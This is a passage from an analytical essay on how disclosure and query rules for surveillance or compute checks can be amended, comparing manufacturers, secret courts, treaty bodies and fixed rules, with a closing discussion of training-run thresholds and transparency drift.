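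The conditions also depend on one another. Suppose a cloud company gives its customers 90 days' notice of a new question that will cover only what they do after that period. A customer who objects can move to another provider in time. If the question also covers two years of stored logs, moving protects only her future activity, and if the company changes the question secretly, she won't know she has a reason to leave. Leaving gives full protection in only two of the 16 possible combinations of the four conditions, where the changes are public and apply only to the future. Where people cannot leave, requiring several independent parties to agree to a change matters much more.

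| Arrangement | Who can amend the rule | Public or secret | What a new question can reach | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer alone | One company | Often secret, if its code is proprietary | New activity, and any logs the device or company keeps | Customers, if there is another supplier |
| A secret court | Officials propose and judges approve | Secret | New and stored data | Almost nobody, since the people affected don't know |
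| A joint treaty body | The governments, by agreement | Usually public once agreed | New inspections, and stored records if the treaty allows | Governments, but not their citizens |
| A fixed rule | Nobody | Public, if the designer publishes it | Nothing, because there are no new questions | Owners, if they can do without the device |

Setting the disclosure rules comes closest to holding the raw data when a secret court approves the rules. Two branches of government have to agree, but the judges usually hear only one side, and the other three conditions all favour the officials. When the American court approved the collection of phone records, the agency held the data, so only the query rule separated that power from the power to set the rules. Congress later improved this by requiring the records to stay with the phone companies, but officials can still reach them with a new query.

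A manufacturer can act more quickly than a court because it needs nobody's consent. Its customers may be able to refuse an update, and researchers can often examine the new version. These are useful limits on a phone maker with strong competitors. They are weaker for AI chips, since a company that depends on Nvidia's hardware may have no good alternative. They are weakest for people whose conversations are processed on chips someone else owns.

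In a joint treaty body, neither government can extend the check alone, and each can threaten to leave. Of the three arrangements whose rules can change, this one probably best protects a government's secrets from new intrusions. It would protect citizens less well if inspectors could run new programs on old records, as Cankaya proposes, because the two governments might agree to ask a question that neither country's citizens would accept.

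As with any shared veto, either government can also block a question that would embarrass it. The four conditions therefore measure how easily a rule-setter can expose people, but are much less useful for judging how well it can shield them. Someone comparing two arrangements should consider both powers, as well as who wrote the first version of the rules.

In the extreme case, the disclosure rule can never be changed. Nobody can then use it to learn anything beyond the answers it originally allowed, but any omission in the first draft is permanent.

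Fixing a rule does not guarantee that it will keep serving the same people. *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (Pozen, 2018) traces how American laws on public disclosure came to serve different political ends. Reformers around 1900 wanted publicity to restrain big business and help build a stronger regulatory state. In recent decades, people have used transparency more to check and shrink government, partly because companies captured the laws on access to official records. Pozen is writing about what institutions must tell the public, but his explanation, that a policy's effects can change with its circumstances even if its wording does not, also applies to a permanent check on a chip. A check on training runs above 10^26 operations might at first burden only a few rich companies. If computing became much cheaper, it might fall mainly on universities and start-ups, while the largest companies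 moved their most dangerous work to methods that the check did not count.
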